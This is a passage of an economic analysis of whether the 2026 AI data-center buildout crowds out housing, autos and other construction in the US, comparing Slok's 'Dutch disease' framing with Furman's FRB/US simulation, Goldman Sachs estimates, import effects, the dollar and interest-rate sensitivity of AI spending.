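How much AI has weakened housing therefore depends mainly on how much it has raised mortgage rates. AI has probably contributed to the increase in rates in 2026, but inflation and the war with Iran explain the timing better. Housing investment was also falling in 2025, before that increase.

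### Autos

Slok named autos alongside housing, but the accounts of his October note give no figures for car sales or production. The main reason for including autos is that many customers borrow to buy cars.

Interest rates affect car buyers less than home buyers, because car loans are shorter. On a six-year, $40,000 loan, a rise in the rate from 7% to 8% increases the monthly payment by about $19, or 3%. On a 30-year mortgage, a rise from 6.32% to 7.32% increases the payment by about 11%. Higher rates could still reduce car sales, but they would have to rise much more to do as much damage as in housing.

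Carmakers also face problems that have little to do with AI. The Trump administration imposed a 25% tariff on imported cars in April 2025, and the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars ended that September. Both changes make cars more expensive for some buyers. Total consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, though it stalled in September, so consumers were not cutting back in general.

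AI might also hurt carmakers by using up memory chips, which modern cars need and which Krugman described as scarce. How much this has cost them is unclear. Of the industries Slok named, the case that the AI boom has done harm is weakest for autos.

### Factories, offices and warehouses

Furman found that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Factory construction fell 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell 13%. Power construction, which includes oil and gas, grew 6%, and some of that was probably for data centers.

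The declines are larger after adjusting for construction costs than they are in dollars. Oxford Economics found that building costs rose by 3.9% nationally. If factory costs rose by the same amount, spending on factories fell by about 19% before the adjustment. To the extent that data centers pushed up costs, the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted declines is also an effect of AI, because developers got less building for their money.

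Factory construction has probably fallen mainly because an earlier boom ended. In 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidizes clean-energy manufacturing. Companies then rushed to build. By August 2026, construction of these subsidized factories had dropped sharply, according to 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank's economists thought this drop had made it easier for data centers to find builders. If so, the fall in factory construction helped the AI buildout, rather than being caused by it.

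Spending on factory construction can fall without manufacturing shrinking. When builders finish a chip plant, construction spending on it stops and the plant starts producing. Manufacturers added jobs in 2026, and investment in industrial equipment grew at an annual rate of 24.7% in the third quarter, Lichtenberg reports. Some of that equipment may be for AI, though, because the category includes turbines and transformers.

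Although the administration meant its tariffs to encourage factory construction, they may have discouraged it by making imported steel and machinery more expensive. The administration has largely spared many AI-related products from its broad tariffs, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). A company equipping a data center might therefore pay little or no tariff on its servers, while a manufacturer pays more for its machines. Part of the gap between AI and other investment is thus a result of trade policy.

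Office construction has been falling for much longer. It peaked at an annual rate of $72.9 billion in February 2020, just before the pandemic led many people to work from home, and had fallen to $45.9 billion by October 2026, according to Peck's figures. The decline began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Warehouse developers built heavily when online shopping surged during the pandemic, so they also had reason to slow down even without competition from AI.

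Contractors' reports suggest that weak demand and scarce resources are holding back other projects. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026) emphasizes weak demand for most types of projects. A month later, the association's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) warned that limited labor and rising costs for materials and borrowing could prevent further growth. AI could have contributed to those shortages and costs, but it is harder to see how it would have reduced demand for warehouses.

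The gap has continued to grow. Factory construction fell again in October (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Contractors' backlogs of agreed work also shrank that month. Anirban Basu, chief economist of another trade association, mainly blamed worsening prospects for the 88% of contractors with no data center work (Obando, 2026, *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*).

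### Why imported equipment matters

Economists calculate GDP by adding up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports to remove goods that Americans bought but didn't produce. If Microsoft buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change.

Furman estimates that imports make up close to 90% of US spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and about 10% of spending on data center construction. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus needs $5.6 billion of computing equipment and $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. At these import shares, the project adds about $5.3 billion to imports and $2.9 billion to GDP, assuming the power infrastructure has the same import share as the buildings.

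US imports of AI-related products have grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports, according to Fortune (2026), which cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. By 2025, AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports.

Imports reduce how much the AI boom adds to the US economy, but they also reduce the strain it puts on other sectors. Making chips in Taiwan doesn't draw workers away from building houses in Ohio. In the example, only the $2.9 billion of domestic spending competes directly for American workers, factories and materials.

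They do much less to relieve the other two shortages that Slok described. A server uses the same amount of electricity wherever it was made, and someone still has to pay for it. If foreigners lend the United States the money, the trade deficit widens and Americans can keep spending as much on everything else. Otherwise, Americans have to pay for the servers by importing less of other things or exporting more of what they produce.

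The second possibility seems to describe much of the boom so far. Furman found that the overall trade balance had changed little, because the deficit in AI-related products surged while the deficit in other goods and services shrank. Tariffs probably explain some of that shrinkage, since they discourage other imports. Krugman similarly observed that foreign investment had not surged as it did in the 1990s. The pattern may be weakening, as trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from annualized growth in the third quarter of 2026, when imports rose and exports fell.

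### Furman's simulation

Furman used a model called FRB/US to estimate what the economy would have looked like without the buildout. Fed economists have used it since 1996 to make forecasts and study policies. Its 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data, describe how households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets affect one another.

Furman first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The gap opened in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, or about $430 billion a year. He assumed that 75% of this went to imports, a larger share than in the campus example because buildings make up less of the spending. He then compared the model's economy with and without this extra spending.

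The domestic part of the extra spending is 25% of 1.3%, or about 0.33% of GDP. In the model, that leads to further changes:

1. People who build data centers spend some of their income, which raises demand for other goods and services.
2. Unemployment falls and inflation rises slightly.
3. The Fed raises interest rates in response.
4. Higher rates reduce spending in sectors such as housing.

The result was that GDP was about 0.3% higher than without the buildout and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower.

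GDP therefore rose by about as much as the domestic part of the spending, which implies that the rest of the economy ended up about the same size as it would have been anyway. Some industries gained from the extra income and others lost from higher interest rates, and these effects roughly canceled out. Since the gains came from only about $110 billion of domestic spending, the losses were probably modest too. It would be hard to attribute most of the $230 billion drop in other investment to higher interest rates.

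Rising share prices make the effect larger. The value of seven companies closely tied to the buildout has more than tripled since the release of ChatGPT, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. People tend to spend more when their shares gain value, and much of what they buy is produced in the US. With these gains included, Furman estimated that GDP was 0.6% higher and unemployment 0.3 points lower. The additional spending also gives the Fed more reason to raise rates, so the boom in stocks probably puts further pressure on housing.

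If data center spending keeps growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028, compared with 0.45% if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP. Continued growth in spending would also put more pressure on interest rates.

Furman cautioned that this result came from only one model. His simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which would let the economy produce more and could ease the competition for resources. It also assumes that people base their expectations on past patterns, so nobody in the model saves or invests differently in anticipation of AI's effects.

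Other omissions matter more for Slok's claim. FRB/US models the US economy as a whole, so it can't show data centers hiring electricians away from home builders in Texas or raising capacity prices in PJM's auctions. The simulation also starts with spending on data centers and leaves out the bonds that companies sell to fund it. If lenders demand higher yields to buy those bonds, other borrowers could lose more than they do in the simulation.

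The result also depends on the trend Furman chose. If companies would have bought more computers than in 2015–2022 even without AI, he attributed too much of the spending to the buildout. If the true import share is above 75%, which he thought possible based on the trade data, the effect on GDP is even smaller.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate of crowding out

In a note published on August 10, 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle looked for specific ways AI might reduce other investment and estimated the effect of each separately. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*, they found three and concluded that claims of a very large boost to growth and claims of severe crowding out were both exaggerated.

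The largest loss is in other technology spending, about $30 billion in 2026, according to the more detailed account in 中金在线. Rindels and Mericle assumed that AI would displace a quarter of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2022, before the boom. Given how quickly AI spending was rising, this came to about $20 billion over the past year.

The rest came from businesses that buy AI services. Rindels and Mericle expected these purchases to rise by about $60 billion in 2026. In a survey, businesses said two thirds of their AI spending came from cuts elsewhere. Most of those cuts were to services that GDP does not count separately, because they are inputs to other products. Rindels and Mericle therefore assumed only 20% of the $60 billion, or $12 billion, would displace spending that would have counted in GDP.

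Non-AI construction lost just over $10 billion, according to one estimate. AI construction had grown by about $45 billion in a year, and the estimate is based on the assumption that a quarter of this growth displaced other projects. Data center projects have gross margins more than twice as high as those on non-tech projects, so contractors have a strong reason to prefer them. In a few states, data centers make up at least half of all nonresidential construction spending.

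But Rindels and Mericle found almost no sign in national data that other private nonresidential construction fell when AI construction rose. Construction wages were not rising noticeably faster in the states with the most data centers. Nationally, they were growing only about one percentage point faster than other wages, though electricians' pay was rising faster.

This evidence is not conclusive. A fast-growing state may attract both data centers and other buildings, which could hide the projects that data centers displace. The overall wage figure also includes many workers whom data centers rarely need. Pay in the specialty trades, which include electricians, was rising 2.7 percentage points faster than in the private sector as a whole.

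Rindels and Mericle considered their one-quarter assumption cautious because they found little displacement. If data centers had instead displaced other construction dollar for dollar, the loss would have been $45 billion, and the total across all three channels would have been about $85 billion, still only around 0.25% of GDP.

The third loss came from higher interest rates. Rindels and Mericle estimated that AI companies' bonds had raised market rates by about 0.05 percentage points, which reduced other companies' investment by about $10 billion. If mortgage rates rose by the same amount, the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan would be about $17 higher. The full increase in mortgage rates between the start of the Iran war and early October added $431 to that payment.

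This part of the estimate is probably the least complete. Like the AMRO study of bond announcements, it leaves out the Fed's response to AI spending, which Slok and Furman both emphasize. Goldman also published the note before much of the autumn's rise in interest rates.

The three losses come to about $50 billion, a little over a fifth of the $230 billion drop in other investment that Furman found. The comparison is rough because Goldman counted only the additional crowding out in 2026, while the drop built up over more than two years. Some of Goldman's lost technology spending would also have gone to computers, which Furman excluded. Still, AI would have to crowd out several times as much investment as Goldman estimated to explain most of the drop.

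Goldman's construction estimate also became outdated quickly. It put data centers at 9% of private nonresidential construction, but by October they were about 13%, judging from Census Bureau figures. Rindels and Mericle expected more crowding out over the next year or two if data center spending met expectations, because the decline in subsidized factory construction would no longer free up builders.

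### Can AI account for 65% of growth?

Much of the gap between Slok's figure of 65% and these estimates arises because they measure different things. According to his November post, AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth over three quarters, out of total growth of about 2%. Goldman expected AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026, according to 中金在线.

Slok did not subtract imports, so AI's percentage and those for other spending can add up to more than 100%. In Lichtenberg's figures for the third quarter, GDP initially appeared to have grown at an annual rate of 3.4%. Consumer spending contributed roughly 2.6 percentage points and companies' additions to their inventories contributed 1.6, which together exceed total growth before counting any AI equipment. The total was lower because trade subtracted 3.3 points. If AI is responsible for 65% of growth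 before imports are subtracted, other spending can still be responsible for far more than 35%.

Slok also counted software, which, together with computers, made the largest contribution to his total. Domestic programmers write most software, so subtracting imports would reduce his figure by less than it reduces Furman's. Suppose, for illustration, that Slok's 1.3 points consisted of 0.7 from computers and 0.6 from software. If 90% of the computers and none of the software came from abroad, AI would have added about 0.67 points, or a third of growth. But much software investment, such as an insurer's new payroll system, has nothing to do with AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that US companies invest about three times as much in software as in computer hardware.

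Federal Reserve economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen used a similarly broad definition of AI spending but subtracted imported computers and parts. Axios reports that this spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports. The net contribution varies this much partly because companies import far more equipment in some quarters than in others.

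Goldman Sachs defined AI investment more narrowly than Slok, counting mainly hyperscalers' capital spending with some additions. Its total for the United States in 2026 was just under $600 billion, which it checked against government data and the profits of companies that supply the buildout. It found that AI's direct contribution to growth would be about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.1 if official statistics counted all AI investment and AI-related exports.

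Accounts of the note differ on how much crowding out, the stock market and higher electricity prices reduce the effect on growth, though the final effect is small in both. 中金在线 reports that they reduce it *to* 0.1 points, while 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026) quotes Rindels as saying they reduce it *by* about 0.1.

Economists also disagree about how well official statistics capture the boom. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, whereas Goldman had argued that imports canceled out that contribution. Morningstar thinks the true figure was 0.6 percentage points, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, undercounts investment in IT equipment.

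| Estimate | What counts as AI | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slok | A broad measure, led by software and computers | No | 1.3 of about 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters |
| Fed economists, in Axios | Software, data centers, power infrastructure and computing equipment | Yes, for computers and parts | 0.14 points of annualized growth in late 2025 and 0.73 in early 2026 |
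| Goldman, in 中金在线 | Hyperscalers' capex and related spending | Yes | About 0.1 points of growth in 2026 |
| Furman | Computers, communications equipment and data centers, above their earlier trend | Yes | GDP 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 |

Slok's percentage may also be out of date. On November 25, the BEA raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If AI's contribution stayed the same, its share of growth over the three quarters would fall to about 60%. But the revision came partly from higher investment, so AI's contribution may have risen too.

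Even a perfect account of imports and software would not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. In September 2025, Furman made a calculation much like Slok's and found that GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year without investment in information-processing equipment and software, according to Fortune (2025). But he did not believe that the economy would have stalled without the AI boom. He reasoned that interest rates would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow, according to *Data center investment drives US economy growth* (Hill, 2025).

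Furman later tried to include those other industries' response in a simulation and got a much smaller number. The economy grew 5% to 6% from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026. If the buildout raised GDP by 0.3% over that time, it accounted for only about a twentieth of the growth, or a tenth including the stock market gains.

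## Does the Dutch disease model fit the AI boom?

"Dutch disease" is a specific way that a boom in one sector hurts others. In Corden and Neary's model, the boom makes domestic services more expensive relative to goods that sell at world prices, which hurts exporters and companies that compete with imports. According to Stocktwits, Slok used the term for a booming sector that draws resources away from other areas of the economy. That description includes the model's resource movement effect, but not its spending effect or the real exchange rate.

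The resource movement effect is the part of the model that fits the AI boom best. Data centers have drawn electricians away from other employers in Abilene and raised the price of power in PJM's territory, though national figures show less sign of either. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices have also risen for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips.

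Memory chips fit the model less well than electricians do, because companies trade them worldwide. If AI makes them scarce, carmakers in Germany and Japan pay more too, so the shortage doesn't put American carmakers at a disadvantage.

### Gas exports and server imports

Gas exports brought foreign currency into the Netherlands and pushed up the guilder. In the AI boom, American companies are buying servers from foreign suppliers, who exchange many of the dollars they receive for their own currencies. This pushes the dollar down unless other foreigners want those dollars to invest in the United States.

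Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies import an extra $100 billion of servers. A country can buy more from abroad than it sells only if foreigners lend or invest the difference. If they invest no more than before, the total trade deficit can't grow, so Americans must export more or import less of other things, by $100 billion in total. A weaker dollar would help bring that about. If foreigners invest an extra $100 billion, the rest of the trade balance doesn't need to change. It worsens only if they invest more than that. If they invested an extra $150 billion, it would worsen by $50 billion, and other American exporters and manufacturers would face the kind of pressure seen in Dutch disease.

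Furman found little change in the overall US trade balance, so the United States has mostly been close to the case with no extra foreign money. The trade balance outside AI improved, whereas Harding and Venables found that resource booms reduce other exports and may increase imports.

This doesn't show that American factories were doing well abroad. Tariffs were discouraging imports, and exports of crude oil and petroleum products were worth 93% more than a year earlier, according to Volkmar Baur of Commerzbank in FXStreet's *US Dollar* (2026). Either could have improved the trade balance outside AI even if machinery exports fell. Baur also thought imports for AI were making the total deficit grow again despite the oil exports. If foreign investment grows faster than those imports, the model will fit better.

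Oil exports resemble Dutch gas much more closely than AI does. Factful Friday's *Will drill baby drill deindustrialise America* argues that the United States already caught Dutch disease from fracking, because importing less energy strengthened the dollar and manufacturers lost sales abroad. This assumes that the overall trade balance had to return to its earlier level, which is not obvious for a country that attracts so much foreign investment. Still, some of what looks like harm from AI in 2026 may be harm from oil.

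### Taiwan and South Korea have the export boom

The countries that make the chips look more like the Netherlands of the 1960s than the US does. Taiwan's exports rose 45% in the year to June 2026, and its trade surplus nearly doubled to $198 billion, about 20% of GDP, according to MUFG's *How AI Is Reshaping FX Markets*. South Korea's surplus more than tripled to $188 billion, about 10% of GDP. The US deficit with Taiwan more than doubled in the year to May, to about $194 billion.

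Under the model, the Taiwanese and South Korean currencies should have strengthened. Instead, the Taiwan dollar fell by about 9% against the US dollar over the past year and the Korean won by about 6%. According to MUFG, this is because much of the export income is leaving again as investment. South Koreans bought a record $114 billion of foreign shares in 2025, including $73.6 billion of American ones, while foreigners have been selling Korean shares.

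Some of the money that Americans spend on chips therefore returns as investment in American companies. This helps explain why the United States has not needed a weaker dollar to pay for so much imported equipment.

Mexico also benefits. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), it supplies roughly a quarter of AI-related imports, more than any other country, because it makes electrical, cooling and networking equipment as well as servers. Its exports to the United States grew by more than 6% in 2025 while Canada's fell, although both faced the same tariff treatment.

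### Are Americans spending income from the boom?

The spending effect depends on income from the boom, and so far the buildout has mostly been an expense for the companies paying for it, which hope to profit later. Construction workers and American chip designers already earn money from the boom, but much of the equipment spending becomes income in other countries.

Rising share prices partly make up for this. Shareholders can spend more as soon as investors expect higher profits, even if the profits never arrive. In Furman's simulation, the gains in AI stocks raised GDP by about as much as the buildout itself. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, thinks the stock market has so far supported spending more than AI companies' capex has, and that it is the more fragile of the two.

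There is little sign that services have become more expensive relative to tradable goods. This change, called real appreciation in the model, would be expected if the spending effect were strong. Fed economists attributed most of the past year's rise in inflation to tariffs, energy and technology goods, which mainly affect tradable products. MUFG calculates that information-processing equipment alone added 0.18 percentage points to core inflation in the year to May, when the Fed's preferred measure stood at 3.4%. New York Fed president John Williams expected housing costs to rise more slowly.

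Tariffs and the war with Iran have made goods more expensive, which may be hiding a smaller effect of AI on the price of services relative to goods.

### What happened to the dollar

The dollar fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026. In April 2025, President Trump's tariff plans frightened investors, and US stocks, bonds and the dollar fell, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November 30, 2026, the dollar index, which compares the dollar with six other major currencies, had reached 104.08, close to a 20-month high, according to Reuters' *Dollar hovers near 20-month high on AI rally, hawkish Fed bets* (2026). A week later it was at its highest since March 2025, according to MarketWatch's *U.S. dollar rally faces a major test* (2026).

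This strong recovery mostly reverses the fall after the tariffs. The index was also around 105 in mid-2024, when AI spending began to rise above its earlier trend, so the dollar has gained little over the whole boom. The real exchange rate may have risen somewhat more if prices have grown faster in the United States than abroad.

Slok linked the dollar to AI three months before his note on Dutch disease. In *The Dollar's Hidden Dependence on the AI Trade*, Slok (2026) wrote on July 13 that net foreign purchases of US shares had reached a record, largely because investors wanted AI companies they could not find at home. He warned that the dollar could fall if AI disappointed these investors, because most had not hedged.

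Hedging changes how much a share purchase affects the dollar. A Dutch pension fund that buys $100 million of American shares first has to buy $100 million with euros. To protect itself against a fall in the dollar, it can agree to sell $100 million later at a fixed rate. That sale roughly cancels the purchase's effect on the exchange rate. A fund that doesn't hedge pushes the dollar up when it buys shares and down when it sells them.

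A change in hedging may even explain the dollar's weakness in early 2025. According to Apollo's *Outlook for the Dollar After Section 899*, foreigners probably kept their American investments but started to hedge them after decades of leaving them unhedged. High US interest rates have since made hedging expensive, as Zhitong Finance's *If the AI boom recedes, I'm afraid the dollar will also plummet* explains.

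Foreigners bought a net $904 billion of US shares in the 12 months to May 2026, including $781 billion by private investors, MUFG reports. For comparison, the US current account deficit, roughly the gap between what the country earns and what it spends, was about $1.12 trillion in 2025. Malika Sachdeva of Deutsche Bank argues that the dollar is becoming less like a refuge in bad times and more like a technology stock.

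This record is compatible with Krugman's view that foreign investment had not surged. He was writing about the balance of payments as a whole, and investors can buy more shares without bringing more money into the country. For example, a fund in London that sells Treasuries to buy Nvidia shares already has the dollars it needs. Foreign governments and central banks sold a net $34 billion of long-term Treasuries over those 12 months, though private foreign investors bought $324 billion. Foreign companies' direct investment in the United States, such as building factories, had not picked up. Since the trade balance had changed little, AI seems to have affected what foreigners buy more than how much they invest in total.

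### Did the dollar fall when AI shares did?

The sharp fall in AI shares in November 2026 was an early test of Slok's warning. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 briefly fell into a bear market, commonly defined as a 20% drop from its peak. But according to Zhitong Finance's *AI交易剧震，美元奔向两年来最长月度连涨!* (2026), the dollar had gained 1.9% that month on Bloomberg's index and risen against every other major currency, as investors looked for safety and expected the Fed to raise rates.

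A few days later, Reuters attributed the dollar's strength partly to a rally in AI shares. If the dollar rose both when AI shares fell and when they recovered, AI shares probably weren't the main reason. Expectations of higher interest rates appear in both accounts. These expectations also help explain why the dollar barely moved on December 4, when the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November.

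MUFG's summer forecast also supports this. The bank leaned toward lower US interest rates and a weaker dollar, but warned that the dollar would probably be stronger than forecast if the Fed took a tougher line on AI-related inflation. The Fed raised rates in September, and the dollar rose.

One month of falling share prices isn't enough to refute Slok's warning, which was about a lasting loss of confidence in AI. The warning may also be right about the long run even if interest rates matter more from week to week, as Pound Sterling Live says. But the evidence so far suggests that AI strengthens the dollar mostly by giving the Fed a reason to raise rates. A strong dollar reduces exporters' sales whatever its cause, but this cause depends on a central bank, which Corden and Neary's model leaves out.

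### Dutch disease caused by foreign capital

Dutch disease can start with foreign loans instead of exports. When foreigners lend a country more, its residents can spend more than they earn, which affects wages and exporters in the same way as spending gas income does. The economists Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro call this a "financial resource curse".

Spain before 2008 is a well-known case. After it joined the euro in 1999, Spaniards could borrow much more cheaply, and banks elsewhere in Europe provided much of the money. By 2007, the current account deficit was almost 10% of GDP, and construction employed about one worker in eight. Spain had no currency of its own to appreciate, so its wages and prices rose faster than Germany's instead, and its exporters became less competitive. When the lending stopped, construction collapsed, and unemployment eventually passed 25%.

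This version resembles the AI boom more than the Dutch gas case does, because foreign investors play a large part in both. But cheap loans caused a housing boom in Spain, whereas mortgage rates rose and the housing sector shrank in the United States in 2026.

Interest rates rose, whereas they should have fallen if foreigners had suddenly become more willing to lend to Americans. The rise suggests that American borrowers, including AI companies and the government, were competing harder for money and attracting some of it from abroad. Obstfeld (2025) similarly rejects the idea that US deficits come entirely from foreign money that Americans have no choice but to spend.

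The American technology boom of the 1990s may be a closer match than Spain. When it ended, capital left and the dollar fell before the productivity gains were clear in the data, as Ngoc Anh (2025) describes. Something similar could happen with AI, but the AI boom has so far lacked the surge in total foreign investment that paid for the earlier one.

### Why housing and autos don't fit well

Housing is a non-tradable sector, and in the popular version of Dutch disease it is the tradable sectors that decline. But the model allows housing to shrink, as services did in the example with 100 workers, if a boom draws away more workers than new spending brings back. The spending effect of AI may well be weak, because so much of the money goes to imports.

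But if home builders were shrinking for that reason, they would have to raise wages to keep their workers, and homes would become more expensive relative to goods. Their workers' pay has grown slowly, which suggests that builders are short of customers rather than workers.

Cars are tradable, so autos should be a better example, but high interest rates and a strong currency affect carmakers differently. High rates on car loans discourage people from buying any car, American or imported, so they would shrink the whole market. A strong dollar makes imported cars cheaper, so people buy those instead of American ones. Dutch disease would therefore reduce American carmakers' share of sales.

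Dutch disease would most clearly hurt a company that Slok didn't mention, such as an aircraft maker that pays American wages and sells to foreign airlines. A rising dollar makes its planes more expensive for those airlines, even though they don't need American mortgages or car loans.

### Crowding out or a two-speed economy?

Other economists have described the same boom as crowding out or as a two-speed economy. The table compares what Dutch disease and crowding out predict.

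| | Dutch disease | Crowding out | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | No prediction in the basic model | Rise | Rose |
| Real exchange rate | Rises | May rise if higher rates attract foreign money | Dollar recovered from its 2025 fall, with little gain since mid-2024 |
| Trade balance outside the boom | Worsens | Could go either way | Improved, with help from oil and tariffs |
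| Industries that lose most | Exporters and competitors of imports | Those that rely on borrowing | Housing and most non-AI construction |

Crowding out fits better, mainly because it explains the weakness in housing. It also fits the drop in construction of offices and warehouses, which can't be imported. But those industries had other problems too, so their decline is weaker evidence for crowding out than it may appear from the table.

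"Two-speed economy" is more a description than an explanation. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevão, 2026) similarly describes AI-intensive sectors as "racing ahead" while construction, manufacturing and rate-sensitive industries fall behind. *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (Singhal, Kortis and Mischke, 2026) argues that AI has yet to reshape investment in the wider industrial economy. Both descriptions could be true even if AI had taken no resources from other industries.

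The difference affects what would happen if the boom ended. In Oman Observer's *There are two economies*, a reprint of an October 2025 column, the economist Natasha Sarin argued that AI investment was supporting the economy despite Trump's damaging policies. If tariffs are holding other industries back, those industries would stay weak without the boom, and the economy would lose its main source of growth. If AI is crowding them out, interest rates would fall and some of them would recover. Furman's simulation falls between these views: the rest of the economy is about as large as it would have been without the buildout, but housing is smaller.

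Few other economists have publicly adopted or rejected Slok's label. Angeloni used it in November, but he worried that technology companies' debt would squeeze investment elsewhere, which is crowding out. Krugman calls the problem crowding out. *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025) reports that Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research used the same term more than a year before Slok's note, when he worried that data centers would make it harder to build homes.

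The Dutch disease model would fit the AI boom better if American AI companies came to earn more from foreign customers than the country spends on imported equipment. AI would then bring in net foreign income, as Dutch gas did, and exporters such as aircraft makers would be at greater risk than home builders.

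## Why have higher interest rates not slowed the AI buildout, and what can the Fed do?

So far, AI companies seem to be ignoring higher interest rates. On October 20, Hoffman (2026) observed in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* that AI giants were still borrowing as rates rose, which weakens the Fed's main tool against inflation. If AI companies don't respond to higher rates, other borrowers have to do all the cutting back.

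AI companies have not faced much of an increase in interest rates, though. The Fed lowered its policy rate from 5.25–5.5% in mid-2024 to 3.5–3.75% by the end of 2025, so the rate was falling for much of the time that AI spending was taking off. By early December 2026, the Fed had raised it by only a quarter of a percentage point. Long-term yields had risen more, but by far less than the five percentage points the Fed added to its policy rate in 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows how AI companies would respond to an increase of that size.

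### A house and some servers

Interest makes up much less of the yearly cost of a server than of a house. Suppose a family borrows $500,000 to buy a house and repays it over 30 years, while a company borrows the same amount to buy servers that last five years and repays it over that time. The table shows what happens if the interest rate is 7% instead of 6%.

| | Yearly payments at 6% | Yearly payments at 7% | Increase |
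|---|---|---|---|
| House, 30-year loan | $36,000 | $39,900 | $3,900 (11%) |
| Servers, five-year loan | $116,000 | $118,800 | $2,800 (2.4%) |

Even at zero interest, the company would repay $100,000 a year, compared with less than $17,000 for the family. Most of the company's payments cover the servers rather than interest, so a change in the interest rate has little effect on the total.

Data centers also include buildings and power equipment, which last longer. Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus contains $5.6 billion of computing equipment. If its owner financed that over five years and everything else over 30, a one-point rise in interest rates would add about $52 million to yearly payments of about $1.5 billion. That 3.5% increase is still far smaller than the family's.

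AI spending could still fall quickly if companies lost confidence in AI, because a company that replaces its servers every five years can also stop replacing them.

### Profits, cash and rivals

AI companies expect high returns, so they can afford to pay more interest. Suppose the company expects its $500,000 of servers to earn $150,000 a year after paying for electricity and staff. It would make a profit of $34,000 a year at 6% interest and about $31,200 at 7%, so it would buy the servers at either rate. But if customers paid 10% less than expected, its profit would fall by about $15,000, more than five times the effect of the higher interest rate. Companies' expectations of future demand for AI therefore matter much more than a small change in borrowing costs.

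The hyperscalers also have large cash flows from their existing businesses. When they spend their own money, they don't have to persuade a lender, though they give up the interest they could earn by buying Treasuries. This protection is weakening because capex now uses up nearly all of that cash flow.

Companies also keep building because they fear falling behind, which Slok emphasized. A one-point rise in interest rates adds about $560 million a year to the cost of $100 billion of servers. A hyperscaler that earns $100 billion a year from its other services, and thinks it would lose 2% of that if a rival had better AI, would expect delaying to cost it $2 billion a year. It therefore keeps building, and its rivals make the same calculation. They might all be better off if they slowed down together, but higher interest rates don't give any of them a good reason to slow down first.

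### Which AI companies feel higher rates?

Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, have less cash and fewer other businesses to rely on. In October, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost about $10 a year more than insuring $100 of Meta's. If a neocloud had to pay 16% interest instead of 6%, the servers in the example would cost it $146,000 a year, leaving a profit of only about $4,000. One more percentage point would reduce that to less than $1,000 and could make the neocloud cancel its order, though the same rise would barely affect a hyperscaler.

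By December, Slok was citing wider credit spreads for hyperscalers and concerns about the long-term profitability of neoclouds, according to 财联社's *美国通胀或已见顶？* (2026). The wider spreads show that lenders have become more worried about hyperscalers, but they don't show that the Fed's rate increase has made hyperscalers build less.

The evidence is more direct for software companies, though few of them build data centers. On November 12, Slok wrote that they were struggling to refinance because rates had stayed high. Their debt due in 2028 had shrunk by 10%, compared with 22% for other borrowers.

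If neoclouds and private developers can't borrow, hyperscalers that rent from them will have to build more themselves or make do with less capacity. Higher rates could therefore slow the buildout even if hyperscalers never respond directly to rates.

### One policy rate for everyone

Even if AI companies respond a little to higher rates, most of the spending cuts come from other borrowers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-point increase in the policy rate reduces AI spending by $10 billion and all other spending by $90 billion. If AI companies spend an extra $50 billion, the Fed can offset it by raising the rate by half a point, but $45 billion of the cuts will come from other borrowers. The Fed could instead leave the rate alone, which would spare those borrowers but allow more inflation.

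Housing makes this choice harder, according to Apollo's October note *The "Higher Rates, Higher Rent Doom Loop" Is a Big Problem*. When rates are high, builders put up fewer homes and apartments. Rents then rise, which adds to inflation and keeps rates high. Housing makes up about a third of the US consumer price index, so a rise in rents would have a large effect on it.

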